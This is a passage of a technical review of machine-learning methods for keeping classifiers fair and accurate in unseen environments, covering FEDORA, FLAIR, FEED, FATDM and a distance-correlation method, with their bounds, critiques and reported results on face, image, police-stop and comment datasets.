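The function $\mathrm{dist}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two joint distributions of input, group and label. It is zero for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that do not overlap. The three terms are the average gap in training, the distance from the target to the nearest training environment, and the largest distance between two training environments.

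Training can lower only the first term. Zhao and colleagues point out that it can't control the second, since that depends on the target. The third depends only on which data the developer collected. Making the environments more varied can bring one of them closer to the target, but it also raises the third term.

For images, the bound is usually too loose to rule out any gap. If one environment has only red digits and the other only green digits, no image can appear in both, so the distance between the environments is at its maximum. The formula then permits a gap of more than 100 percentage points.

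The constant is also too small. Suppose the flag from the running example is raised for half of each group in training, but for 60% of one group and 40% of the other in the target. The groups are the same size throughout, and a raised flag always implies the same chance of a positive label. A classifier that follows the flag has no parity gap in training and a gap of 20 points in the target. The two distributions are 0.071 apart, so the formula allows a gap of at most 10 points. The constant $\sqrt{2}$ would be right for the average of a quantity that varies by at most 1, but with equal groups the terms that make up $\rho$ run from −2 to 2. Doubling the two distance terms corrects the bound for equal groups whose sizes don't change.

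### Parity where base rates differ

The two halves of the definition conflict. Zhao and colleagues assume that images with the same label share a semantic factor, so $T$ can turn any positive case from one environment into any positive case from another. Invariance then requires the same decision for every positive case, and likewise for every negative one. Only four yes-or-no classifiers do this: one that is always right, one that is always wrong, one that accepts everybody, and one that rejects everybody. If base rates differ between the groups in any training environment, the always-right and always-wrong classifiers have a parity gap there, so only the two that ignore the input satisfy the definition exactly.

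The tolerances hardly help. If both groups have the same error rates, a tolerance of 0.0125 for each environment and base rates of 50% and 30% limit TPR − FPR to about 0.06, compared with 0.6 for the flag.

The synthetic images make the conflict less severe. FEDORA draws the new sensitive factor independently of the label, so both groups have the same base rate in a synthetic batch, apart from chance. Group and label are therefore not associated on average, although Zhao and colleagues describe these environments as having an arbitrary association between them. In such data a classifier can reach parity without losing accuracy, for the same reason that reweighting helped Makar and colleagues with their chest X-rays. The conflict remains in the real images, because the fairness penalty applies to them too.

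### A stable chance of the label and separable factors

FEDORA also assumes that a given input from a given group has the same chance of a positive label in every environment. The association between group and label can then change only if the inputs change too, as when more of the men in a set of pictures are visibly cooking. This assumption is reasonable if people can tell the label from the image. It fails for an imperfect medical test like the flag, which is right less often about group 1 in environment 2 than in environment 1. A transformation that never changes a label also can't produce environment 2, because it can't turn a population with 40% positives into one with 30%.

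The third assumption is that the factors are independent and that an encoder can separate them. None of the penalties used to train $T$ involves the label, so nothing makes the semantic factor carry it. When the task is to recognize people over 50, signs of age such as wrinkles could end up in the style factor. FEDORA would then give an old face a random style, perhaps with smooth skin, and keep the label "over 50". The invariance penalty would train the classifier to ignore wrinkles. Similarly, the sensitive factor has to reveal the group, but no penalty removes the group from the semantic factor, so a redrawn image may still look like a woman when its new group is "male".

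For images, the style and sensitive factors are each just two numbers. This limits how much information about the label can leak into them, but also how varied the synthetic environments can be. In the paper's examples, the digit or face stays recognizable while colours and backgrounds change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FEDORA may work badly if the data have more than three factors, the factors are correlated, or the environments don't share the same semantic content.

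### Results on four datasets

The experiments compare FEDORA with 19 other methods, 12 for domain generalization and 7 that also deal with fairness. Each environment serves in turn as the unseen target while the others provide the training data. Fairness is measured by a parity ratio, which is one group's positive prediction rate divided by the other's, inverted if it exceeds 1, so a ratio of 1 is fair. The table gives averages over the targets, for ordinary training (ERM) and then for FEDORA.

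| Dataset | Environments | Groups | Task | Parity ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ccMNIST | Three digit colours | Background colour | Is the digit above 4? | 0.48 → 0.71 | 97.2% → 96.8% |
| FairFace | Seven racial categories | Sex | Is the person 50 or older? | 0.51 → 0.70 | 93.1% → 93.4% |
| YFCC100M-FDG | Three periods | North America or elsewhere | Indoors or outdoors? | 0.80 → 0.92 | 68.8% → 83.1% |
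| New York police stops | Five boroughs | Black or not | Did the person have a weapon? | 0.90 → 0.97 | 59.1% → 60.0% |

FEDORA had the best average ratio on all four datasets, but its lead over the next-best method was small on FairFace. FATDM, which is also designed for accuracy and fairness in unseen environments, reached 0.67, and FEDORA's ratios on several targets varied by 0.15 or more between runs.

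The improvement on FairFace was uneven. The ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.87 on East Asian faces, from 0.68 to 0.98 on Southeast Asian faces and from 0.67 to 0.94 on Black faces. It hardly moved on Latino faces (0.57 to 0.58), and on Indian faces it fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48.

The true labels are also unequal by this measure. Among the Latino faces, the share of people over 50 in one sex is 0.48 times the share in the other, so a classifier that made no mistakes would score 0.48, less than FEDORA did. On Middle Eastern faces, a perfect classifier would score 0.87, while FEDORA scored 0.54. Averaged over the seven categories, a perfect classifier would score about 0.66. Ordinary training therefore produced predictions that were less equal than the true labels, and much of FEDORA's improvement could have come from correcting errors that fell unevenly on women and men.

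On YFCC100M-FDG, FEDORA correctly classified 93% of the photographs from each of the two later periods but only 63% of those from before 1999. Ordinary training reached 41% accuracy on the oldest photographs, worse than a coin toss, so part of FEDORA's lead may come from a baseline that failed to train properly.

The digits result is not credible. In the environment with green digits, the paper reports a parity ratio of 0.98 and an accuracy of 97.9%, but the ratio for the true labels is 0.43. If the two backgrounds are equally common and half the digits are above 4, the base rates are 30% and 70%. To close nearly all of that 40-point difference, the error rates on the two backgrounds must sum to about 39 points, so accuracy can be at most about 80%.

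### Which parts of the method matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of FEDORA to see what each contributes. The table shows FairFace averages.

| Version | Parity ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.70 | 93.4% |
| No sensitive factor, so copies keep their group | 0.49 | 93.1% |
| No synthetic images | 0.58 | 91.7% |
| No fairness penalty | 0.42 | 93.0% |

Here, training for invariance without the fairness penalty gave a lower parity ratio than ordinary training. Applying the penalty to real images alone brought the ratio to 0.58, and adding synthetic images raised both the ratio and the accuracy further.

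The comparison isn't entirely clean. The version without a sensitive factor also replaces the invariance penalty with an ordinary classification loss on the copies. In the printed algorithms for the second and third rows, the fairness term lacks its absolute value, so a gap in favour of one of the groups would not be penalised. That may only be a slip in the write-up, but if the code did the same, their results understate what a proper penalty could achieve.

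Raising the fairness weight $\lambda_2$ from 0.01 to 10 increased parity and reduced accuracy, as expected. The tolerance tests show how large this trade-off was. Each cell gives the parity ratio and the accuracy.

| Tolerances | FairFace | YFCC100M-FDG | New York stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict (0.025) | 0.70, 93.4% | 0.92, 83.1% | 0.97, 60.0% |
| Looser parity (0.25) | 0.53, 94.0% | 0.88, 88.7% | 0.86, 61.7% |
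| Looser invariance (0.25) | 0.62, 93.1% | 0.91, 81.5% | 0.86, 58.0% |

Strict parity lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on FairFace and greatly improved the ratio. On YFCC100M-FDG, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and improved the ratio only slightly. Accuracy and parity were both better under strict invariance on every dataset. On these figures, a developer who has to relax one constraint would do better to relax parity.

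### FLAIR

*Learning Fair Invariant Representations under Covariate and Correlation Shifts Simultaneously* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same multiplier updates but imposes parity differently. Its method, FLAIR, splits an input into two factors, content and style. Because it has no sensitive factor to redraw, it has to handle group information within the content factor.

It does this by sorting the content factors of each group into a few clusters, three or four in the experiments. The average of a cluster is its prototype. FLAIR replaces each person's content with a blend of the prototypes of that person's group, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each cluster. The fairness penalty is

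$$\sum_{k} \left| \gamma_k^{1} - \gamma_k^{0} \right|$$

where $\gamma_k^a$ is the average weight of the $k$-th prototype in group $a$. If 30% of the men fall in the first cluster, so should 30% of the women.

Matching these shares gives parity only if the classifier treats the paired prototypes alike, and the penalty doesn't require that, because each group has its own prototypes. If there are two clusters and each group is split evenly between them, the classifier could accept both of the men's prototypes and neither of the women's. The penalty would then be zero, but the parity gap would be 100 points. In Li and colleagues' plots, the penalty also brings the two groups' representations closer together, so a gap this large is unlikely.

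FLAIR also requires each person's group as an input when it makes a decision. This can reduce the accuracy lost to parity, but FLAIR can't be used where the law forbids using that information.

| Dataset | Groups | Parity gap, ERM → FLAIR | Accuracy, ERM → FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | Digit colour | 22.1 → 15.7 points | 96.6% → 91.9% |
| New York police stops | Sex | 11.3 → 7.3 points | 62.6% → 60.7% |
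| FairFace | Sex | 2.6 → 0.7 points | 94.1% → 97.1% |

The environments are angles of rotation, boroughs and racial categories. FLAIR narrowed the gap on all three datasets and lost accuracy on two of them. On FairFace, where the task was to recognize people over 60, accuracy rose by 3 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to better invariant features for complicated images. Their explanation is consistent with the result for DDG, which separates content from style without any fairness constraint and reached 97.5% accuracy.

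FLAIR also did best on a measure of individual fairness, which is how closely a person's prediction matches those of the most similar people in the data. FLAIR replaces each person's content with a blend of three or four prototypes, which makes a high score easier to achieve because it removes many of the differences between individuals.

### FEED

*FEED* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps FEDORA's three factors and synthetic images but replaces its single fixed classifier with a good starting point, from which the classifier can adapt to a new environment using a few labelled examples. This makes FEED a method for domain adaptation, which is easier than training one classifier to work in every environment.

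FEED uses meta-learning, which imitates the later adaptation during training. It splits a batch of training data in two, copies the current network, adjusts the copy on the first half, and measures the adjusted copy's loss on the second half. It then changes the original network so that the next adjusted copy will have a lower loss. Both updates use FEDORA's three-part loss and its multipliers.

FEED's formal definition of fairness is weaker than FEDORA's. It requires only that the signed gaps of two environments sum to zero, so equal gaps in opposite directions would satisfy it. However, the loss FEED minimizes uses absolute values, so such gaps don't cancel in training.

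Jiang and colleagues reran FEDORA alongside FEED. They report the parity gap instead of the ratio, and each cell shows accuracy followed by the gap in points.

| Dataset | ERM | FEDORA | FEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ccMNIST | 98.1%, 40.2 | 97.2%, 37.9 | 98.5%, 39.1 |
| FairFace | 90.4%, 5.9 | 92.1%, 3.9 | 91.6%, 3.3 |
| YFCC100M-FDG | 87.9%, 7.7 | 89.0%, 6.3 | 89.3%, 4.4 |
| New York police stops | 62.0%, 7.7 | 62.1%, 8.0 | 62.5%, 3.7 |

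FEED had a smaller gap than ordinary training on every dataset, by 4 points on the police stops and by about 1 on the digits. If the other methods did not get the same examples from the target, part of that advantage comes from the extra data.

FEDORA looks weaker here than in its own paper. On YFCC100M-FDG, its lead in accuracy over ordinary training shrinks from 14 points to 1, because ordinary training now reaches 87.9% instead of 68.8%. On the police stops, its parity gap is no smaller than ordinary training's. With green digits as the target, its parity gap is 39 points, which is consistent with the limit on accuracy but not with the earlier ratio of 0.98.

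None of the three methods came near parity on the digits. The gap was about 75 to 80 points for red digits, 39 for green ones and close to zero for blue ones, which is roughly how much the labels differ between backgrounds. A classifier that gets 97% or 98% of the digits right has to reproduce nearly all of that difference, whatever penalty it was trained with.

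## Can error and unfairness in an unseen environment be bounded and reduced together?

Zhao and colleagues' bound on the parity gap in an unseen environment has three terms, and training can lower only one of them. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, had already derived bounds on error and unfairness, each with three terms, two of which training can lower. Their method, FATDM, trains the classifier to reduce those two terms in each bound. Their fairness criterion is equalized odds, which a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies regardless of base rates, so low error and low unfairness are at least compatible goals.

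### Bounds that training can tighten

With $n$ training environments and a loss that never exceeds $C$, the bound on the expected loss in the target is

$$R^t \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R^i \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,C\,\min_i \mathrm{dist}\big(P^t_{X,Y}, P^i_{X,Y}\big) \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,C\,\max_{i,j} \mathrm{dist}\big(P^i_{Z,Y}, P^j_{Z,Y}\big)$$

To measure unfairness, Pham and colleagues take the difference between the groups' average scores among positives and add the same difference among negatives. The bound on this gap is

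$$\text{gap}^t \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \text{gap}^i \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,\min_i \sum_{y,a} \mathrm{dist}\big(P^t_{X|y,a}, P^i_{X|y,a}\big) \;+\; \sqrt{2}\,\max_{i,j} \sum_{y,a} \mathrm{dist}\big(P^i_{Z|y,a}, P^j_{Z|y,a}\big)$$

As before, dist is the Jensen–Shannon distance. The three terms are the same as in FEDORA's bound, except that the last distance, between training environments, compares representations, $Z$, instead of inputs. Scans from two hospitals may look very different, but a network can shrink this term by learning a representation that ignores the difference.

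The proof uses the fact that the average of a bounded quantity can't change much between two distributions that are close. Pham and colleagues apply this first between the target and the nearest training environment, then between that environment and each of the others, and average the results. Computing a representation from an input can't move two distributions further apart, so they can state the distance to the target in terms of raw inputs, where it doesn't depend on the model.

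In the running example, the fairness bound is exact. The flag goes up equally often in both environments for people with the same label and group, so both distances are zero, and the bound gives a gap of zero in environment 2. The error bound is looser. With environment 1 as the only training environment, it is 30.5% for environment 2, where the flag's actual error rate is 20%.

For images, these bounds are usually too loose to serve as guarantees, and FEDORA's is no exception, but they are still of some use in choosing what to minimize.

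### Which invariance to train for

Many methods for domain generalization try to hide the environment from the classifier, which amounts to marginal invariance. Pham and colleagues argue against this with a lower bound on the sum of the average training error and the target error. Their conclusion is right, but the bound is extremely weak because it involves the fourth power of a small distance. For environments 1 and 2, where 40% and 30% of people are positive, the bound is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The simpler bound used earlier for parity between groups gives 10 points for the same two environments.

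They therefore train for class-conditional invariance across environments, $Z \perp E \mid Y$, to keep the error low. To keep the classifier fair, they add $Z \perp E \mid Y, A$, which means that the representations of sick women have the same distribution at every hospital, as do those of sick men, healthy women and healthy men.

These invariances can preserve both fairness and accuracy exactly in an unseen environment that is a mixture of the training environments, such as a clinic that draws 30% of its patients from one training hospital's population and 70% from another's. If $Z \perp E \mid Y, A$ holds in training, the clinic has the same equalized-odds gap as the training hospitals. If $Z \perp E \mid Y$ holds and every hospital has the same share of positives, the error is the same too. The theorem doesn't cover a hospital with a new kind of scanner, because that hospital isn't a mixture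 of the training hospitals.

Under the theorem, a large fairness gap in the training environments carries over to the unseen one just as a small gap does, so FATDM also needs a fairness penalty. Pham and colleagues prove that an invariant representation always exists with the example of pure noise, which is invariant and perfectly fair but useless for prediction.

Together, the two invariances imply equalized odds when the mix of groups within each class varies between environments, though the paper doesn't mention this. Suppose women make up 60% of sick patients at one hospital and 30% at another. The distribution of representations among sick patients is a weighted average of the women's and men's distributions. If neither of those changes between hospitals, the average can stay the same only if sick women and sick men have identical distributions.

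### Density matching

The usual way to enforce this kind of invariance is to train the network against a discriminator, a model trained to predict a case's environment from its representation. FATDM would need one discriminator for each label and one for each combination of label and group, or six for two labels and two groups. Pham and colleagues warn that training becomes very unstable as the number of discriminators grows.

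They avoid the problem by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, they train two translators, networks that turn an X-ray from one environment into one that could have come from another. They use StarGAN and CycleGAN, existing systems for translating images between styles. One translator matches images of patients who share a label, and the other matches images of patients who share both a label and a group.

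In the second stage, they train the classifier with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \omega\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

The last term penalizes the squared distance between the representation of each image and that of the copy made by each of the two translators. This penalty is provably enough for both invariances if the translators can be inverted and match the distributions exactly.

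Matching distributions doesn't guarantee that a translator preserves what matters about a patient, though. If two hospitals each have as many mild cases as severe ones, a translator could turn every mild case into a severe one and every severe case into a mild one, and the distributions would still match. The invariance penalty would then train the classifier to ignore severity. CycleGAN and StarGAN tend to make minimal changes to images, which makes such a swap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

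### Results on chest X-rays

Pham and colleagues tested FATDM on two tasks from the Boston X-ray collection, detecting an enlarged heart and detecting edema. In the enlarged heart task, the groups were women and men, and the environments were four age ranges. In the edema task, the groups were the age ranges, and the environments were copies of the collection rotated by 0 to 60 degrees. Each environment served in turn as the unseen target. Every method compared included a penalty for violating equalized odds.

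They varied the strength of that penalty and plotted error against unfairness in the target. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, with 1 − AUROC as the error, so smaller is better. "Average" compares the groups' average scores, as in the bound, and "full" compares their whole score distributions.

| Task | Comparison of scores | ERM | Best other method | FATDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
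| Enlarged heart | Average | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart | Full | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Edema | Average | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Edema | Full | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Across both tasks and all measures of error and fairness, FATDM had the smallest area in 38 of 40 comparisons. On the enlarged heart task, the other invariance methods mostly did no better than ordinary training, even though all of them had the fairness penalty. This fits the theory, since none of them makes the representation invariant within each combination of label and group.

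The areas don't show how large the advantage is, because Pham and colleagues rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1. A difference of one percentage point in error could span most of the error axis. On edema, the advantage was also much smaller when they compared full distributions, so part of FATDM's success there was in matching averages.

When Pham and colleagues held the total number of images fixed, both FATDM and ordinary training did best on edema with two training environments and worst with three. They suspect that adding an environment brings the training data closer to the target but makes it harder to achieve low error and invariance across all the training environments.

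### Bounds based on mutual information

Two groups can have the same average score but different error rates. If every sick woman scores 0.6, while half of the sick men score 0.3 and the other half 0.9, the averages are equal. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier detects all of the sick women and only half of the sick men. In *Fair Domain Generalization*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason to replace FATDM's bounds. They also object that FATDM's fairness bound covers only two labels and two groups, and that the number of distributions to match grows with the number of classes and environments.

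Their bounds use mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\,\log \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

The mutual information $I(U;V)$ is zero when $U$ and $V$ are independent and positive otherwise. In environment 1 of the running example, with groups of equal size, decisions that follow the flag carry about 0.01 bits of information about the group. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. Conditional mutual information, $I(U;V \mid W)$, is the mutual information between $U$ and $V$ among cases that share a value of $W$, averaged over the values of $W$. Given the label, the flag's decisions carry no information about the group, because they satisfy equalized odds.

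Let $R^s$ be the loss on the pooled training data, and let TV be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound on target loss is

$$R^t \;\le\; R^s \;+\; C\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P^t_{X,Y}, P^s_{X,Y}\big) \;+\; C\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(E;\, \hat{Y}, Y)}$$

Target loss is at most the sum of the training loss, a penalty for how far the target is from the pooled training data, and a penalty for how much predictions and labels reveal about the environment.

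Lian and colleagues define the fairness gap as the average distance between two groups' predictions, taken over all labels and all pairs of groups. With two labels and two groups, it is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. For $k$ labels and $m$ groups,

$$\text{gap}^t \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\,I(A;\hat{Y} \mid Y,E)} + \sqrt{2\,I(E;\hat{Y} \mid Y,A)}}{k\,m\,p_{\min}} \;+\; \frac{2}{k\,m}\sum_{y,a}\mathrm{TV}\big(P^t_{X|y,a}, P^s_{X|y,a}\big)$$

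Training can lower two quantities in the fraction. One is how much predictions reveal about the group among people with the same label and environment, and the other is how much they reveal about the environment among people with the same label and group. The sum at the end depends on the unseen target, so training can't change it.

The proof resembles the one for FATDM's bounds, but goes from the target to the pooled training data, and from there to each training environment. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by the square root of an information measure whose average over environments is the mutual information between the environment and the predictions.

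The constant $p_{\min}$ is the share of the training data in the rarest combination of label and group. Mutual information averages over everyone, so a classifier can treat a rare combination very badly without raising the mutual information much. The fairness gap, however, gives every combination equal weight. Dividing by $p_{\min}$ allows for the worst case but loosens the bound.

With two labels and two groups, the denominator is 1 if all four combinations are equally common. The group information then adds less than 5 points to the bound only if it is below 0.00125 nats. For comparison, a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. If sick women are 1% of the training data, the limit falls to 0.000002 nats, and no realistic test could confirm that a deep network meets it.

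The error bound holds without its information term. The loss on the pooled data is by definition the loss on the mixture of training environments, and going from that mixture to the target can add at most $C$ times the total variation distance. The theorem therefore gives no reason to hide the environment from the classifier. The reason for hiding it has to be that features which vary between the training environments are likely to change again in the target. That is plausible, but only experiments can support it.

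### From the bounds to a training objective

Taken together, the bounds suggest minimizing the training loss and three information terms. One of the three turns out to be redundant. Given the label, the information that a prediction carries about environment and group together splits up in two ways:

$$I(E;\hat{Y} \mid Y) + I(A;\hat{Y} \mid Y,E) \;=\; I(A;\hat{Y} \mid Y) + I(E;\hat{Y} \mid Y,A)$$

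None of these terms can be negative, so if both terms on the left are small, both on the right must be small too. It is therefore enough to train for

- low classification error,
- little dependence between group and prediction, given label and environment, and
- little dependence between environment and prediction, given the label.

The identity also shows why fairness may depend on invariance. Lowering $I(A;\hat{Y} \mid Y,E)$ makes predictions fair within each training environment. But if $I(E;\hat{Y} \mid Y)$ stays large, so does the sum on the left, and a large sum does not guarantee that predictions for each group are stable across environments.

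Lian and colleagues also claim that minimizing classification loss is equivalent to maximizing the information between predictions and labels. Low loss does imply high information, but the reverse isn't true, because a classifier that is always wrong carries as much information about the label as one that is always right. The mistake doesn't affect the method, which minimizes the ordinary loss.

### Distance correlation

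Mutual information is hard to estimate for a representation with hundreds of numbers, so the method replaces it with distance correlation. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relationships. If a feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and everyone with a nonzero value belongs to group 1, the feature determines the group, but the correlation between them is zero. With unlimited data, distance correlation is zero only when two variables are independent.

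It works by comparing pairs of cases. Let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between cases $i$ and $j$ in the representation, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between the same two cases in a set of features that describe their groups. From each distance, the algorithm subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the overall average. With $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ and $\tilde{b}_{ij}$ for the results,

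$$\mathrm{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_{ij}\,\tilde{b}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_{ij}^2 \;\sum_{i,j} \tilde{b}_{ij}^2}}$$

If people with similar group features tend to have similar representations, the products are mostly positive and the result is well above zero. To condition on the label, or on label and environment, the algorithm computes the sums within each class or combination and adds them up.

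The group features, $U_A$, come from a network that Lian and colleagues first train to recognize the group and then freeze. A second frozen network provides environment features, $U_E$. These features can capture that two members of a group look more alike than two others, which simpler group and environment labels can't. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the version with labels was 4.4 points less accurate and had an equalized-odds gap 3.6 points larger.

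Replacing distance correlation with a neural estimate of mutual information made the results much worse, with an accuracy of 78.9% and a gap of 13.8 points on CelebA. The estimator approximates a lower bound on the mutual information, and reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the information itself falls. Switching to HSIC, another measure of dependence, made much less difference, with accuracy within 2 points of distance correlation's and the gap within 0.2 points.

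If the method computes the penalty batch by batch, the estimate must be very noisy on the dataset of internet comments, where training used batches of 8 comments that have to cover six combinations of label and environment. A combination with only one comment adds nothing to the penalty. For a combination with two, the formula on its own gives exactly 1 as long as the comments differ in both sets of features, whether or not their groups are related to the representation.

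### One model for many trade-offs

The full training objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{dCor}(U_A, Z \mid Y, E) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{dCor}(U_E, Z \mid Y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the invariance penalty. Normally a developer has to train a new network for each value of $\lambda$. Lian and colleagues instead draw values of $\lambda$ at random during training and feed them to the network along with the image. After training, the developer can choose a trade-off by changing that input.

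They evaluated 100 values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.99. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting beats on both accuracy and fairness. If one setting gives 88% accuracy with a gap of 8 points and another gives 86% with a gap of 10, only the first can be on the front. A larger $\lambda$ generally lowered both the gap and the accuracy, and fewer than 10% of the values departed from this trend.

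To compare methods by a single result, they rescaled accuracy and the gap so that the lowest observed value of each became 0 and the highest 1. They then took the point on each front closest to the ideal of the highest observed accuracy and the smallest observed gap. They appear to have chosen this point using target results that a real developer wouldn't have.

### Each constraint alone and both together

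The experiments cover three datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Groups | Training environments | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour, 3 classes | Sex and age, 4 groups | Wavy hair, straight hair | Bangs |
| AffectNet | Facial expression, 7 classes | Race, 4 groups | Ages 30–49, 50–69, 70+ | Ages 0–9 |
| Jigsaw | Toxicity of a comment, 3 levels | Gender mentioned, 3 groups | Obscenity, insults | Attacks on identity |

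Lian and colleagues trained with each penalty alone, with both and with neither. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy in the target, followed by the equalized-odds gap in percentage points.

| Dataset | Fairness penalty | Without invariance penalty | With invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | No | 82.8%, 14.2 | 89.6%, 13.5 |
| CelebA | Yes | 79.4%, 13.8 | 88.7%, 8.2 |
| AffectNet | No | 62.8%, 15.0 | 69.8%, 15.2 |
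| AffectNet | Yes | 59.4%, 14.8 | 68.9%, 8.4 |
| Jigsaw | No | 82.4%, 17.8 | 87.4%, 18.8 |
| Jigsaw | Yes | 81.4%, 15.5 | 86.3%, 9.7 |

Without the invariance penalty, the fairness penalty narrowed the gap by only 0.4 and 0.2 points on the two face datasets and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on each. On the comment dataset, it narrowed the gap by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1 point. When added to the invariance penalty, the fairness penalty narrowed the gap by 5.3, 6.8 and 9.1 points on the three datasets and lowered accuracy by about 1 point on each.

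The invariance penalty alone raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points but did almost nothing for fairness, and on the comments the gap grew by a point. The small gap in the last column appears only when both penalties are used, as the chain of inequalities suggests. Results typically varied by about one point over three runs, much less than the drop in the gap with both penalties.

The fairness penalty may have done so little by itself because the network became fair on the training environments and then lost this fairness in the target, which is how Lian and colleagues interpret it. But they report the gap only in the target, so the penalty may instead have achieved little even in training. The reported point is a compromise between accuracy and fairness, and a larger $\lambda$ might have narrowed the gap while lowering accuracy further. The large improvement on Jigsaw is a little surprising, given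 how noisy the penalty must be with such small batches.

### Comparison with other methods

The next table again gives accuracy and the equalized-odds gap. DANN uses adversarial training to hide the environment, without a fairness constraint, and FairHSIC penalizes dependence on the group, without an invariance constraint.

| Method | CelebA | AffectNet | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | 88.6%, 15.5 | 66.8%, 16.5 | 84.2%, 17.7 |
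| FairHSIC | 82.4%, 12.5 | 62.4%, 12.6 | 79.4%, 15.6 |
| FEDORA | 85.7%, 10.6 | 65.8%, 10.2 | 84.4%, 12.6 |
| FATDM | 85.4%, 10.9 | 65.6%, 9.8 | 85.7%, 12.3 |
| Lian and colleagues | 88.7%, 8.2 | 68.9%, 8.4 | 86.3%, 9.7 |

FEDORA, FATDM and the new method all have smaller gaps than methods that impose only one constraint. This supports the ablation, because the three enforce invariance in quite different ways. The new method has the smallest gap on every dataset and is 0.6 to 3.3 points more accurate than FEDORA and FATDM. However, FEDORA as described in its paper penalizes the parity gap, so a comparison on equalized odds doesn't measure what it was built to reduce.

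The new method's lead shrank when Lian and colleagues changed the target on AffectNet from young children to people aged 70 and over. Its accuracy was 68.1%, not meaningfully different from FATDM's 67.9%. Its fairness gap was modestly smaller, at 6.0 points compared with 7.5.

They also divided the AffectNet training data into two, three or five age ranges. Accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.9% and then 69.7%, and the gap fell from 8.8 to 8.4 and then 8.1 points. These changes are about as large as the variation between runs. Pham and colleagues' worst result came with three environments, so the two papers together don't establish that finer divisions help.

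### The same approach for parity

None of these experiments measures demographic parity. Lian and colleagues leave it out deliberately, because it doesn't depend on whether predictions are correct. A small equalized-odds gap in the target is little evidence of parity there. In environment 2 of the running example, following the flag satisfies equalized odds exactly, yet an employer who hired by that rule would have a selection ratio of 0.52, far below the four-fifths threshold.

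One could derive a similar bound for parity by comparing each group's inputs without conditioning on the label. But the part of the bound that depends on the target would then include any change in base rates. When group 1's base rate falls from 30% to 10%, the share of the group with the flag falls from 38% to 26%, so this part is 12 points, whereas for equalized odds it is zero. Adding the 12-point gap in environment 1 gives a bound of 24 points, which is exactly the gap in environment 2. No invariance penalty could remove the extra 12 points without making the classifier rely less on the flag.

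## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Researchers who propose a training method usually also choose the datasets, run the competing methods and choose the metrics. FEDORA, FATDM and the method of Lian and colleagues each outperformed the competing methods in the paper that introduced it, but FEDORA's lead mostly disappeared when Jiang and colleagues reran it.

### Six methods on the same faces

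Lin and colleagues used Face4FairShifts, their collection of 100,000 faces in four visual styles, to compare six methods meant to keep a classifier fair and accurate in a new environment. They held out each style in turn as the unseen target, and the task was to recognize elderly people. Two of the methods are new here. FCR penalizes a classifier whose fairness is inconsistent across environments, and FVAE is designed to separate information about the group from the rest of the representation. The table gives accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

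| Method | Accuracy (groups by sex) | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy (groups by race) | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 78.9 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 72.3 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| EIIL | 76.1 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 69.1 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| FVAE | 74.6 | about 15 | 15.4 | 72.8 | about 17 | 17.7 |
| FATDM | 81.4 | 13.3 | 15.2 | 73.3 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| FLAIR | 82.3 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 74.2 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
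| FEDORA | 82.2 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 74.5 | 16.0 | 14.6 |

In Face4FairShifts, FEDORA and FLAIR have the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gaps, although they barely beat FATDM when groups are defined by race. Four of its seven authors had also worked on FEDORA or FLAIR. The results could still be right, but researchers tend to know how to get the best performance from their own methods.

In the same comparison, the ranking changes on UTK-FairFace, which joins two older face collections and treats each as an environment. With groups by sex, FCR had the smallest parity gap (8.2 points, against 9.0 for FEDORA). With groups by race, EIIL had the smallest gap by far (10.3 points, against 14.0 for FEDORA), but also the lowest accuracy. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary classifier, so they don't show how much unfairness any of the methods removed.

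### Accuracy when positives are rare

Lin and colleagues also tested six methods without fairness constraints on the same age task. Five of them had an accuracy of about 88%, but their F1 scores were very different. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true positives that the classifier finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

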